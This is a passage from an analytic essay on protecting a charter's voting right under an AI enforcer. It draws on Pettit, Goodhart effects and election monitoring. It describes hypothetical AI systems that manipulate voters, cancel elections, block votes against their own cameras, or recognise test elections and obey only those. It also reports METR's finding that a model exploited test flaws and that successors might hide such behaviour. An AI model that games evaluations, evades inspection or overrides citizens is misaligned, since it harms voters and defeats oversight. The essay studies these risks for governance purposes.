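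An AI system could pass the influence test by copying Black more closely. Black makes sure that Jones decides as Black wishes, rather than overruling him afterward. Similarly, the system could watch the polls and begin persuading voters only if C was about to win. It would still obey a vote for C, so testers who set the ballots to C would measure an influence of 1. To catch it, they would have to change voters' preferences before the campaign began and see whether C still lost.

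### A system that predicts the vote

Suppose an AI system can predict how every adult would vote, and it cancels the election and enacts the result it predicts. Testers have no ballots to change. If they change people's preferences instead, the system gets a perfect score, because it would have enacted a different plan if people had preferred it.

Cancelling the election is an open breach of Article 1, so this is not a hollow right. But people lose more than a ceremony, including the ability to notice mistakes. If the system predicts 98 percent of elections correctly, it will get about one wrong in the next 200 years, and nobody will know which. It must also predict the effects of a campaign that never takes place, in which people would have heard new arguments and perhaps changed their minds.

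In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019), the philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a similar arrangement, in which a robot with no will of its own runs the state and does whatever citizens wish. He thinks no robot could keep the law up to date as people's sense of their own interests changed, but better technology might overcome that. His other objection applies even to a robot that predicts citizens' wishes perfectly. Somebody has to install it, and unless people can later ask whether to keep it and act on the answer, each new generation lives under the will of those who installed it.

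Even if the system also predicted how people would vote on its removal, the only evidence that they wanted to keep it would come from the system. The influence test should therefore count only what people bring about through their own acts, such as casting a ballot. Predictions could still inform people before an election, if they remained free to vote differently.

### Pettit on control without goodwill

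Pettit belongs to a republican tradition that considers people unfree if someone else can interfere in their basic choices at will, even if he never does. In *Democratic control* (2012), Pettit applies this idea to the state. He requires that people have an "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious influence" on government, and that this influence push the government in a direction they find acceptable. Influence is unconditioned if it doesn't depend on the ruler's willingness to go along with it, and efficacious if it leaves the ruler too little discretion to impose his own will.

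The demand for unconditioned influence is a response to the case of a good ruler. A benevolent king might treat his subjects well only because he wants historians to remember him kindly. A virtuous king would treat them well even without that reason, but power could still corrupt him, or he could have a moment of weakness. In both cases his subjects keep their liberties only while his goodwill lasts. Pettit's historical example is the Stamp Act, which the British Parliament repealed in 1766 after complaints from the American colonies. At the same time, Parliament declared that it had full power to make laws binding the colonists. The colonists had influenced the outcome, but nothing obliged Parliament to listen to them again.

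Testers could look for this weakness by changing the ruler's aims as well as the votes. Suppose two governments both carry out whichever energy plan wins the vote. One fears a general strike, and the other is an AI system that nobody can resist.

| Government | Voters' influence if it is content with either plan | Voters' influence if it strongly prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| Fears a general strike | 1 | 0.9 |
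| Cannot be resisted | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary influence test would find no difference between the two governments today, but voters under the AI system would lose all their influence if the AI came to care about the result.

The overruling system and the predictor both fail Pettit's demand. Voters under the overruling system get only the plans it allows, and nothing forces the predictor to act on its predictions. Pettit also imagines a committee that always decides by standards the whole community shares. He concludes that it dominates people even if its decisions are good, because nobody can make it follow those standards.

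His solution is difficult to apply to a society run by AI. He expects the "resistive character of the citizenry" to keep popular influence independent of the government's goodwill. People without a counterweight to the AI could not resist it, so on his view even an AI enforcer that obeyed every vote would be their master. A promise to obey would not make their influence independent, because the promise would itself depend on the enforcer's goodwill.

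### When the ruler has shaped the votes

In the third case, the AI system obeys every vote, including votes it dislikes, but it also runs the news and the assistants that people talk to all day. If it favors plan A, the majority votes for A with a probability of 0.9. If it favors plan B, that probability is 0.1. The voters' influence is 1, because their ballots always decide. But the system's own influence on the ballots is

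P(majority votes for A | system favors A) − P(majority votes for A | system favors B) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

The influence formula misses this because setting the votes cuts them off from whatever caused them. That kept a shared weather forecast from looking like control, but here it hides the ruler's main source of power. To fix this, we can also measure the ruler's *sway* over the votes, using the calculation above, and treat high influence as control only if the sway is low. AI systems have out-persuaded elite debaters in experiments, which makes a large sway conceivable, but those experiments did not measure sway over an electorate.

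No democratic government has a sway of zero, because ministers campaign. With rival parties and a free press, a government might have a sway of 0.1, and few people would say that it had chosen its own voters. Sway also depends on how the system persuades people. If the system could use only accurate and complete evidence, it would be less able to win a majority for whichever plan it preferred, because the evidence would usually favor one plan.

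Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference with a person's choice, so a system that uses them to win votes is wrong under his theory. The theory is less useful for judging a system that tells everyone the truth all day and has no rival.

### Outcomes that move in the wrong direction

For Pettit, control is influence that gives a process a direction. In an example that Ingham (2015) takes from him in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, a person waving her arms in a busy intersection influences the traffic but doesn't control it, while a police officer who does the same imposes a pattern on it.

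With two plans, a negative influence shows that votes push the outcome the wrong way, but with three this is easier to miss. Suppose a vote for A produces B, a vote for B produces C, and a vote for C produces A. The outcome depends entirely on the votes, so this system would pass a test that checked only whether votes made a difference, even though no majority ever gets what it voted for. If testers applied the formula to A by comparing votes for A with votes for B, they would find an influence of 0, because neither vote produces A. They would find −1 only by comparing votes for A with votes for C, so they need to check each option against all the others.

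Even a government that sincerely respects people's values can respond perversely, as Ingham shows with an example based on Pettit's model of democracy. The government may adopt any policy allowed by all the principles that everyone accepts. Two citizens, here called Ada and Ben, disagree about three policies, x, y and z. They both accept efficiency, which allows all three, and equality of opportunity, which allows only x and y. Ben also accepts a principle of merit, which allows only y. The government likes z best, then x, then y. Equality of opportunity rules out z, so the government chooses x, which Ben finds unacceptable.

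Then Ben changes his mind. He gives up both merit and equality of opportunity, and adopts a principle that allows only x. He now fully supports the government's policy. But efficiency is the only principle that he and Ada still share, so his change of mind leaves the government free to switch from x to z, which he finds unacceptable.

A natural remedy is to forbid the government to switch from one policy to another unless someone has gained a reason to prefer the new policy or lost a reason to prefer the old one. Ingham proves that if there are at least three options, a government that follows this rule and always respects universally accepted principles must have a dictator, meaning one citizen whose principles it obeys whatever everyone else thinks. He considers the rule on switching the least compelling of the requirements, and suggests that a government might escape the problem by also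 considering how strongly people prefer each policy.

"In the intended direction" should therefore mean that the polity usually becomes more likely to adopt an option when more people vote for it. It cannot mean that a change in someone's views never has an unwelcome effect. Testers can measure whether support has the intended effect by, for example, raising an option's support from 40 to 60 percent and seeing whether it wins more often.

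### Landslides and permanent minorities

Suppose 650,000 people vote for plan A and 50,000 for plan B. An investigator who changed a few ballots would find no influence, although the voters together had full control. The investigator can avoid this mistake by changing enough votes to reverse the majority.

The 50,000 may still have a justified complaint if they belong to a religious minority that loses on every issue, election after election, because the majority's control does little for them. IEET, a technology think tank, describes this as Pettit's "sticky minority" problem. Testers can't detect it from one landslide, since any group of 50,000 would be powerless in that election. They would have to check across many votes how often the group could have changed the result by switching sides. If its opponents on energy are sometimes its allies on schools, it will be able to change some of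 those results.

To solve this, Pettit relies on individuals' ability to contest decisions, for instance in court or on the streets, as well as on voting. He proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether their influence is effective enough. Suppose a planning decision lowers the value of a woman's house. She can regard the decision as bad luck, like storm damage, if officials had to weigh her interests equally with everyone else's, but she has reason to resent it if they could ignore people like her. Colorado State University's *Democracy what why how* (2025), a handout on this theory, notes that the test leaves government some discretion but requires authorities to face resistance if they exceed it.

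A permanent minority that fails this test has been wronged, but Article 1 may still have effect, because the voters together still control policy. The influence of lasting groups should be measured separately from that of the electorate.

### Choices that no majority may make

Suppose 600,000 people want to take the vote away from 300,000 northerners. Article 1 gives every adult a vote, and the AI enforcer upholds it whatever the majority says. The majority's influence over this question is zero, as it was over plan C, but most people would think the enforcer is protecting political rights here.

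Pettit explains how you can stay in control even when someone limits your choices. Suppose you travel abroad on impulse more often than you can afford, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. If you ask for it on a Friday evening and he refuses, he interferes with your plans, but on terms you set.

A constitution differs from the passport because the citizens it governs never all agreed to its terms. Pettit answers that people can still share control over a state if they have equal access to the influence that sets its limits, and if everyone prepared to live on equal terms with others is ready to accept those limits. He wants a constitution to have popular support but not to be amended too easily or too quickly.

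This suggests testing whether voters can amend a limit when an ordinary majority can't override it. If the charter allowed amendments by two-thirds of voters in two successive elections, testers could set 70 percent of the votes in favor of an amendment both times. If the amendment took effect, people would still control the limit. If the enforcer blocked it, the limit would look much more like the secret protection of the system's power supply.

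Even then, most people would not want the northerners to lose the vote just because 70 percent of the polity had turned against them twice. A permanent limit is easier to defend if it protects each person's equal share in political control, because people who lost that share could not take part in later decisions. A permanent limit that protects an AI system's energy supply cannot be defended this way. No test can establish that difference, because it depends on what the limit is for.

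### The case for benevolent rule

All these repairs assume that influence is worth having. Someone who cares mainly about results could disagree if an AI system predicted the effects of each policy far better than any voter, wanted nothing for itself and gave everyone's interests equal weight. Under an elected assembly, 5,000 people could die because voters misunderstood a flood risk, whereas the system would have built a flood wall. People already leave surgery to surgeons because they care more about surviving than about directing the operation. Each citizen would also lose almost nothing by giving up her own chance of deciding an election, because that chance is so small.

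The usual reply to defenders of benevolent rule is that rulers change. Pettit admits that his case against virtuous rulers would lose its force if they could not lose their virtue, but he calls this idea fantastical, which it is for human rulers. Developers might one day be able to make an AI system's aims permanent, which nobody could do with a king's, so defenders of benevolent rule have a better argument now than they had in the eighteenth century.

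A defender of influence can answer that votes insure people against bad rule. Suppose the AI system's rule is worth 100 a year to people and an elected government's is worth 90. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that the system turns against people permanently, after which its rule is worth nothing, whereas voters can replace a bad government. The system's expected total value falls below that of elected governments in the twenty-first year, or after more than 2,000 years if the annual risk is only 0.01 percent. The insurance argument is therefore strong unless somebody can show that the risk is tiny.

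To oppose benevolent rule even then, the defender must hold that influence matters apart from its results. She might believe, as Pettit does, that living under a will one can't control is itself a wrong, or that people partly work out what is good for them by deciding things together, so no system could know it in advance. Either way, if the flood wall would have saved 5,000 lives, she must say that self-government can be worth some loss of life, and roughly how much. Few people would accept unlimited loss, but most would probably accept some, since they don't think a country should give up its elections whenever a foreign power could run it slightly better.

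Pettit adds that if a state's right to rule rests on the benefits it provides, people have reason to seek a new regime when it fails, for example by letting the economy collapse. People who control their state can respond by changing the policy or the government. Under a benevolent AI system, people would have good reason to replace the system after such a failure but no way to do so.

### Building the repaired criterion

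Combining the repairs gives a more demanding test. Voters control a matter to the extent that outcomes vary with their votes, in the direction they intend, across the range of choices they might make. The power they are trying to control must also not have produced those votes. Article 1 keeps its substance only if voters have this control over high-stakes matters. Each part of the test requires testers to measure some things and judge others.

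| Requirement | What testers can measure | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes vary with votes | How often a changed vote changes the outcome | How much influence is enough |
| In the intended direction | Whether more votes for an option make it more likely | What voters meant by a vote that covered several issues |
| Across the range of choices | The lowest influence over any option tested | Which options to test, and which a constitution may exclude |
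| On matters with high stakes | Costs and the number of people affected | How to compare different kinds of stakes |
| Votes not produced by the ruler | The ruler's sway over the votes | How much sway, and what kind of persuasion, is acceptable |

Suppose testers obtain the following results for the charter's polity.

| Matter | Share of stakes | Lowest influence | System's sway |
|---|---|---|---|
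| Energy | 40% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wealth | 30% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Policing | 20% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Parks and schools | 10% | 1 | 0 |

The system obeys most votes on policing but would block one to remove its cameras, so the lowest influence is 0. Testers who missed the cameras and ignored the system's sway might conclude that voters controlled everything. If the testers require an influence of at least 0.5 and a sway of no more than 0.3, the voters' reach is 50 percent, covering energy, parks and schools. If they accept a sway of up to 0.6, the reach rises to 80 percent.

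Using the lowest influence may seem harsh, since voters still decide most things about policing. Testers could treat the cameras as a separate matter with its own stakes, which would raise the voters' reach by the stakes assigned to the rest of policing. But they should not count the cameras as a small exception, because cameras that watch everyone could also affect what people dare to say about energy and wealth. Testers should publish the full table and their thresholds so that people who disagree with their judgments can recalculate the result.

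These measurements show how the system, with its present aims, would respond to votes, so the testers would also have to repeat them on copies with different aims.

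## What happens when rights are policed through indicators

The repaired influence test is too slow and expensive for everyday use. Answering a single question takes 600 runs of a simulated polity, 200 for each of three possible votes. An enforcer that oversees 100 public decisions a year, as well as thousands of appeals and requests for consent, needs quicker evidence. It would probably rely on *indicators*, measurable signs such as turnout, the share of seats with more than one candidate, or the number of days an appeal takes.

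Indicators can be good evidence as long as little depends on them. If turnout in one district drops from 70 to 40 percent, the enforcer has a reason to investigate. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) cites the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. A *Goodhart effect* is the loss of an indicator's value as evidence once rewards or judgments depend on it.

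This could happen under the charter in two ways. Ministries, parties and companies might game the indicators because the enforcer judges them by the results. Or the enforcer's developers might train it on the indicators, so that it pursues high turnout instead of the control that high turnout seemed to show. A more capable enforcer would be better at catching a cheating ministry, but if its own training were at fault, greater capability could make things worse because it would be better at raising the indicators.

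### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the link between an indicator and a goal can break.

A *regressional* effect occurs when the enforcer picks out districts with high scores, because those scores tend to be partly luck. Suppose it scores every district on how well its elections work. The average score is 50, and half the variation between districts reflects real differences while the other half is noise. Districts that score 80 will then merit about 65 on average. Every imperfect indicator has this effect, but the enforcer can allow for it if it knows how noisy the scores are.

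An *extremal* effect occurs when someone pushes an indicator beyond the range in which it was informative. Cutting the average appeal time from 300 days to 60 would help a woman who has lost her disability payment, but cutting it to six minutes would probably mean that nobody reads her file. Such effects are harder to anticipate, as *Embedded Agency* points out, because the relationship between an indicator and what it measures can change sharply outside the familiar range.

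In a *causal* effect, the enforcer changes the indicator without changing what made it informative. People are more likely to vote when they think it matters, so turnout is some evidence of whether votes have influence. If the enforcer fined everyone who stayed at home, turnout might reach 95 percent without votes gaining any influence, and it would then mostly reflect people's wish to avoid the fine.

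*Adversarial* effects come from people with other aims. A party that wants its safe seats to count as contested could pay a friend to stand against its own candidate. Manheim and Garrabrant connect such cases with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort what it monitors. They also retell a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. An enforcer that rewarded agencies for every error they corrected on appeal could likewise end up with more errors, since an agency can easily make obvious mistakes and then correct them.

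Pursuing an indicator can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that which of these happens depends on how often the gap between the indicator and the goal is extremely large. Suppose most districts report their turnout with small errors, but a few report almost 100 percent because they invent voters. The districts at the top of the ranking will then mostly be ones that invented voters, and an enforcer that told the other districts to copy their methods would make elections worse.

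### Better indicators, less control

Suppose the developers reward the charter's enforcer for high turnout, contested seats and fast appeals. After ten years, turnout has risen from 70 to 92 percent and the share of contested seats from 60 to 100 percent. The average appeal takes one day instead of 200. But the voters' reach, meaning the share of the stakes settled by decisions that respond to the vote, has fallen from 50 to 10 percent.

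The enforcer has limited money, staff and computing power. At first it used much of this for engineers who explained the power grid to assembly members and drafted alternatives to the AI system's energy plans. The engineers did not improve any of the three indicators, so the enforcer moved those resources to mobile polling stations, candidates' deposits and faster judges. Members who no longer understand the grid approve whatever plan they receive. Energy makes up 40 percent of the stakes, and without it the voters control only parks and schools. This happened without anyone falsifying a number or intending to weaken Article 1.

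Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that this can happen under quite general conditions. In their mathematical model, people value L features of the world, and a robot maximizes a score that depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. They assume that

- people always want more of every feature,
- resources are limited, so people cannot have unlimited amounts of everything, and
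- the robot goes on raising the same score as far as it can.

If the robot settles in a final state, every feature missing from its score will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of those features a little and use the freed resources to increase something in the score, so it would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about four features but include only two in the score, and the squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100. The same rule fits the charter if the enforcer has 100 units of effort. Reaching level 5 on any feature then takes 25 units and reaching level 6 takes 36, so each further step takes more effort than the last.

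| Stage | Turnout | Contested seats | Speed of appeals | Reach | Sum of the three indicators | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.2 | 12 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

The enforcer's first changes improve elections and courts, which had been short of resources. After stage 2 the enforcer does more harm than good, but the indicators keep rising, giving ten years of apparent steady progress. Adding up the four levels also makes stage 4 look better than it is, because turnout matters little when the votes control nothing.

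The loss in this example is limited because reach can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result for cases where an unmeasured feature can fall far enough. If pushing the world too far in any direction always leads to something impossible or undesirable, then maximizing any fixed, incomplete score eventually pushes people's well-being below any given level. Diminishing returns are one common reason this condition holds.

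The easiest assumption to dispute is that the features compete for resources. If people would stop voting once the assembly lost control of energy, an enforcer that wanted high turnout would have to protect reach as well. The model leaves out the possibility that one feature supports another in this way. That possibility is a good reason to choose indicators that are hard to raise without the substance of the right, but an enforcer might still find it cheaper to raise turnout by fining non-voters than by employing engineers to protect reach.

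### Election observers in Ghana

Governments and parties were gaming indicators long before AI, and one field experiment measured how. Ghana's electoral commission expected to register 800,000 new voters before the 2008 election but registered nearly two million. Some people had registered again by mistake after losing their cards, but the two main parties also accused each other of transporting supporters to register illegally. Extra names on the register let people vote more than once, and the margin in the presidential runoff was under 50,000 votes.

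In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln worked with a Ghanaian coalition of observers to study how parties responded to monitoring. They randomly chose 13 constituencies to receive observers and compared them with 26 that received none. Within the 13, they randomly selected about a quarter of the electoral areas for unannounced visits, which let them test whether party agents who met an observer took their buses to another registration center.

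Between 2004 and 2008, the number of registered voters grew by about 26 percent in the average area. Growth was 3.5 percentage points lower in areas observers visited than elsewhere in the same constituency. But each observed area raised growth in unobserved areas within five kilometers by 2.7 points. Growth appeared to be 4.1 points lower throughout the constituencies with observers, although this estimate is less certain.

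Together, these estimates imply that registration growth was 7.6 points lower in an observed area with no observed neighbors than in a constituency without observers, but only 1.4 points lower in an unobserved area close to one observed area. An enforcer that looked only at the places it had visited would therefore greatly overestimate its success. Registration growth is an indirect sign of fraud, and observers could have lowered it by making officials slower or more careful. But that would not explain why registrations rose nearby, so displacement by the parties is the better explanation.

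Ichino and Schündeln estimate that observers still prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies, after allowing for those that moved elsewhere. *Electoral Fraud or Violence* cites several other studies in which observers reduced fraud.

### Abuses that leave less evidence

Governments can also replace an abuse that monitors record with one that monitors are likely to miss. The United Nations monitors countries that have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees liberty and security. In *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the strategic shift* (2015), Payne and Abouharb found that governments that had joined were more likely than others to switch from killing opponents to making them disappear. When there is no body or witness, a government can deny the abuse and point to a falling number of killings.

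The comparison doesn't prove that joining the Covenant caused the switch, because countries that join may differ from the rest in other ways. Governments also used disappearances before the Covenant existed. Abouharb's own summary, The Conversation's *Forced disappearances are on the rise*, traces the modern practice to Nazi Germany. It also reports that the number of countries with at least 50 cases rose from 12 in 2012 to 19 in 2015, but the count doesn't show why. *Explaining Disappearances as a Tool of Political Terror* supports the general idea, arguing that better reporting and growing demands for accountability pushed certain regimes toward hidden repression. Criminal groups have a similar motive because, as Global Initiative points out, disappearances keep recorded homicides low.

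In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali traced the history of torture techniques that cause great pain but leave few marks, such as electric shocks and forced standing. He argued that public monitoring encouraged police and soldiers to use them. This historical evidence can't show how much of the shift to these techniques was due to monitoring. But an inspector who counted scars could conclude that torture had become rarer when only the methods had changed.

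Governments can respond to monitoring in a similar way by keeping a right in form while emptying it of effect. An enforcer that checked only whether rights formally exist could therefore make hollow rights more common.

### AI systems that cheat on their tests

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when developers optimize AI models too hard against an imperfect indicator, in this case a score. It described the models of the time as too weak to manipulate the score on purpose, but warned that later models might.

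By 2026, AI models were cheating on tests often enough to make a measurement of their abilities unreliable. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that a new OpenAI model could complete half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable.

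The model also reasoned about METR's evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR thought a better-behaved successor could be more worrying because it might have learned to avoid detection.

The same problem would affect anyone who inspected an AI enforcer. Suppose inspectors start with a 20 percent estimate that the enforcer is gaming its indicators, then inspect it and find nothing. If they would have caught gaming 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If they would have caught it only 10 percent of the time, the chance is still about 18 percent. A clean inspection is therefore much weaker evidence when the system is good at hiding.

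METR's tests show that a capable AI system can pursue a score in ways its designers tried to rule out, which makes it unwise to train an enforcer on turnout and trust it not to cheat. The tests were about software, so they don't show that an AI system would falsify an election. METR also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Remedies and their costs

An enforcer could check a few cases thoroughly instead of all of them superficially. Officials can prepare for inspections they see coming, and *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* (2018) notes that they may work out where election observers will go and commit fraud elsewhere. Random selection prevents this, but the party agents in Ghana could still drive away once an observer arrived. It would be safer to audit past decisions, when officials can no longer change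 where or how they acted, for example by rechecking a sample of rejected appeals.

An audit's chance of catching a loss of control also depends on how it samples decisions. If voters have lost control of only the five decisions that carry 97 percent of the stakes, an auditor who picks ten of the year's 100 decisions at random has a 42 percent chance of including at least one of those five. Picking in proportion to the stakes raises the chance to 97 percent on the first draw. This method requires a fair estimate of the stakes, and each audit would take a lot of work because it would require something close to the full influence test.

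Keeping indicators secret makes them harder to game. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, argues that people who understand the goal but don't know the indicator have more reason to pursue the goal itself. But people gradually work out the indicator by seeing who gets rewarded, and insiders may reveal it. Manheim therefore thinks secret indicators work better if organizations change them after each use, as schools do with exam questions. AI systems that could compare thousands of rewards would presumably work out an indicator sooner than people would.

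The enforcer could also publish a list of 20 indicators and draw three by lottery at the end of the year. If a ministry had spent the year improving its scores on only three of them, there would be a 60 percent chance that none of those three were drawn. The drawback is that a ministry that did good work might still score badly on the three drawn. A lottery also can't help if all 20 indicators fail to measure the same thing. Adding a fourth indicator for the number of candidates per seat would not have saved the assembly's engineers.

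People affected by a decision may notice harm that no indicator covers. Residents know that their new flats are damp even if the enforcer measures only how many of them gave consent. But a low number of complaints is poor evidence that no one has been harmed. In Ghana in 2008, there were 1.2 million more new registrations than the commission had expected, yet people challenged only about 0.4 percent of all new registrations, or roughly 8,000. Voters also can't complain about losing control of energy policy if they don't know they have lost it. And if the enforcer judged ministries by how many complaints they received, ministries would have a reason to make complaining difficult. Complaints should therefore be investigated, but their number should not count toward anyone's score.

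Another remedy is to limit how hard the enforcer pursues any indicator. It could aim for turnout of at least 75 percent and gain nothing from exceeding that. In the table above, an enforcer that stopped at stage 2 would have done only good. But Manheim warns that limits can become targets. After regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. A ministry that had to answer appeals within 60 days might let simple cases wait 59 days.

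Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two further limits. The first forbids the robot to change anything outside its score. Raising the score then always helps, but the enforcer would have to know everything people care about to avoid changing it. Under the second, people review the results at short intervals and choose a new score each time, based on what matters most then. In the table, reviewers who saw reach fall below the other features would add it to the score.

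This second approach provably improves things if the robot works slowly enough for people to keep up, doesn't waste resources, and doesn't stop people from changing the score. If the robot may waste resources, it could do great damage for a tiny gain, and the only completely safe choice in the model is to switch it off at once. The reviewers must also be able to see the unmeasured features. A sensible arrangement would use cheap indicators every day and have independent testers measure reach every year or two, with the power to change what the enforcer pursues.

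### Secret indicators and the rule of law

People can obey the law only if they can find out what it requires. A government that punishes people for breaking secret rules violates a basic principle of the rule of law, so an enforcer that used secret indicators to protect political rights might seem to undermine those rights.

It matters whether the enforcer hides the duty or only the method of checking it. Tax authorities publish the tax rates but don't announce whom they will audit. The charter's energy ministry could have a public duty to carry out the plan that won the vote. If the enforcer secretly compared fuel deliveries with the ministry's reports and found that the ministry had carried out another plan, the ministry could not complain that it hadn't known its duty.

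The ministry would have a good complaint if the enforcer dismissed the minister under an unpublished standard, such as requiring her staff to answer at least 80 percent of letters within a week. The indicator would then be a secret law. To avoid this, the enforcer could use secret indicators only to decide where to investigate, and base any penalty on a published duty. It should afterwards disclose the indicator and explain its reasons, so that the ministry can challenge them in court. The drawback is that officials will then know what to game next time.

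Secrecy also makes the enforcer harder to supervise. The enforcer could choose indicators it knew would embarrass a particular party and claim it had planned to use them all along. To guard against this, it could deposit a sealed list with a court before the year began, to be opened afterwards. Even so, Manheim points out that secrecy can damage trust in a fair system, and that public authorities face a higher standard of fairness than private firms. Secret checks are easier to justify against ministries than against ordinary citizens, who have less power to abuse and fewer means of defending themselves.

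### Gaming the influence test

Counterfactual influence is harder to game than turnout because the straightforward way to increase it is to let votes change outcomes, which is most of Article 1's purpose. But officials could still raise the measured figure without giving voters more control.

Officials could inflate a vote's measured influence by offering two energy plans that differ only in where to put one wind turbine. The vote would decide between them every time, so it would score 1 for influence. Testers can prevent this by comparing options that differ substantially. Officials could also put dozens of street names to a vote to raise the share of matters that voters control. Weighting each matter by its stakes would correct this, but then officials would have reason to exaggerate the importance of street names. An AI system could also recognize the simulated elections used for testing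 and obey the results of only those.

An enforcer that sincerely tried to maximize influence could cause different problems. It might let a narrow majority take the vote away from a minority, since protecting the minority limits what the majority can control. Or it might hold a new vote on energy every month and abandon half-built power stations whenever a few thousand people changed their minds. Votes would then determine almost everything, but people would struggle to carry out any plan that took more than a month.

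Testers should therefore use the influence test to find where voters have lost control, and developers should not reward the enforcer for a high score. The enforcer also needs a way to recognize when raising the score no longer serves the voters. Article 1 as written doesn't provide one, because it guarantees a vote every four years without stating what the vote is for.

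## How to write a right so that an AI enforcer protects its substance

Drafters can improve Article 1 in at least six ways, including by stating what the vote is for. Each of the six drafts below keeps the vote every four years and adds something to it.

1. *Detailed rule:* "The assembly alone sets taxes, the energy plan and the police budget, and votes on each of them every year."
2. *Broad standard:* "Every adult is entitled to an effective share in governing the polity."
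3. *Purpose clause:* "The vote exists so that the adults of the polity together control the public decisions that most affect their lives. Anyone who applies the charter must read it in that light."
4. *Ban on circumvention:* "Nobody may move a decision out of the voters' control. If someone does, the power to make it returns to the assembly within 90 days."
5. *Required level:* "Decisions that respond to the vote must carry at least 60 percent of the stakes of all public decisions."
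6. *Power over outcomes:* "The enforcer must preserve people's power to bring about the outcomes they might want."

### What each draft adds

Under the detailed rule, a ministry knows its duty and a citizen can point to a breach. The German court's list of sensitive areas in the Lisbon judgment has the same advantage. But a list will omit computing power if its drafters hadn't heard of it. The assembly could also obey the rule by voting every year for an energy plan it can't assess. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that rules in ordinary language can never fully specify what someone should do, and describes the hope that they could as a dead dream of legal formalism.

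The broad standard covers everything, so it covers computing power from the first day. Its weakness is that "effective" can be read in different ways. One enforcer might think a share is effective if officials count the ballot, and another might demand that voters control the budget. The purpose clause leaves less room for the first reading. A ministry that moved energy policy elsewhere and let voters decide only park hours would have to explain how that election gives people control over the decisions that most affect their lives, though people would still disagree about which decisions those are.

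The ban on circumvention adds a remedy, which returns the power to the assembly without requiring proof that the ministry meant any harm. This may achieve little if the assembly no longer employs anyone who understands the grid, and a hasty return could cause blackouts. The draft also needs an exception for open delegation, or the assembly could never let a central bank set interest rates. And it assumes that the assembly had the power in the first place, but the assembly never had control over computing power.

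The required level applies no matter how the voters lost control, but whether a government meets it depends on the thresholds used to measure reach. The charter's polity had a reach of 50 or 80 percent depending on how much sway the testers accepted, so it could either break the fifth draft or comply with it. Governments could also game a fixed level. One with a reach of 75 percent could give away another 15 points without breaking the rule.

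### Measuring people's power over outcomes

The sixth draft requires some account of what people's power is. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose one that an AI system could calculate and pursue. Their system doesn't try to learn what anyone wants. It considers the many things a person might want and estimates her chance of achieving each one if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. Her power is then

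power = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is her chance of achieving one possible goal. Someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power, and each doubling of her options adds another bit. The squares reward reliability. A woman who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses with four different outcomes, her chance of each is 1/2, the squares add up to 1, and she has 0 bits.

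The score doesn't depend on what people actually want, so the system can't raise it by making them want something easier. The system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist did that. In a small simulation, a robot with this objective shared a grid with a simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, although it had no information about which square the person wanted to reach.

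The system must also weigh one person's power against another's. The 2025 version divides 1 by each person's effective number of options (the sum in brackets above), adds up the results, and tries to keep the total low. If a man falls from two options to one, the total rises by 1/2. A woman who starts with two options can lower it by less than 1/2, however many she gains, so her gain can't make up for his loss. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to protect a person's last remaining choice.

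But the gains of two women could make up for it. If both went from two options to five, the total would fall by 0.6, and the system would accept the man's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that k other people with two options each can never outweigh him if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

where ξ sets how strongly the system dislikes inequality. The earlier version used ξ = 1. To protect one adult under the charter from the combined gains of the other 999,999, ξ would have to be about 20. At that setting, the system would pay attention almost only to the people with the least power.

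Elections cause a more serious problem, because the measure counts each person separately. Suppose voters must choose between energy plans A and B, and these are the only two goals that matter. With no information about what the other million voters want, the system treats each as equally likely to vote for either plan. A voter's own ballot almost never decides the result, so her chance of getting the plan she wants is about 0.5004, whichever plan that is. Her power is log₂(2 × 0.5004²), or about −1 bit. If an enforcer cancelled the vote and always built A, her chance would be 1 if she wanted A and 0 if she wanted B, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. By this measure, cancelling the vote would increase everyone's power.

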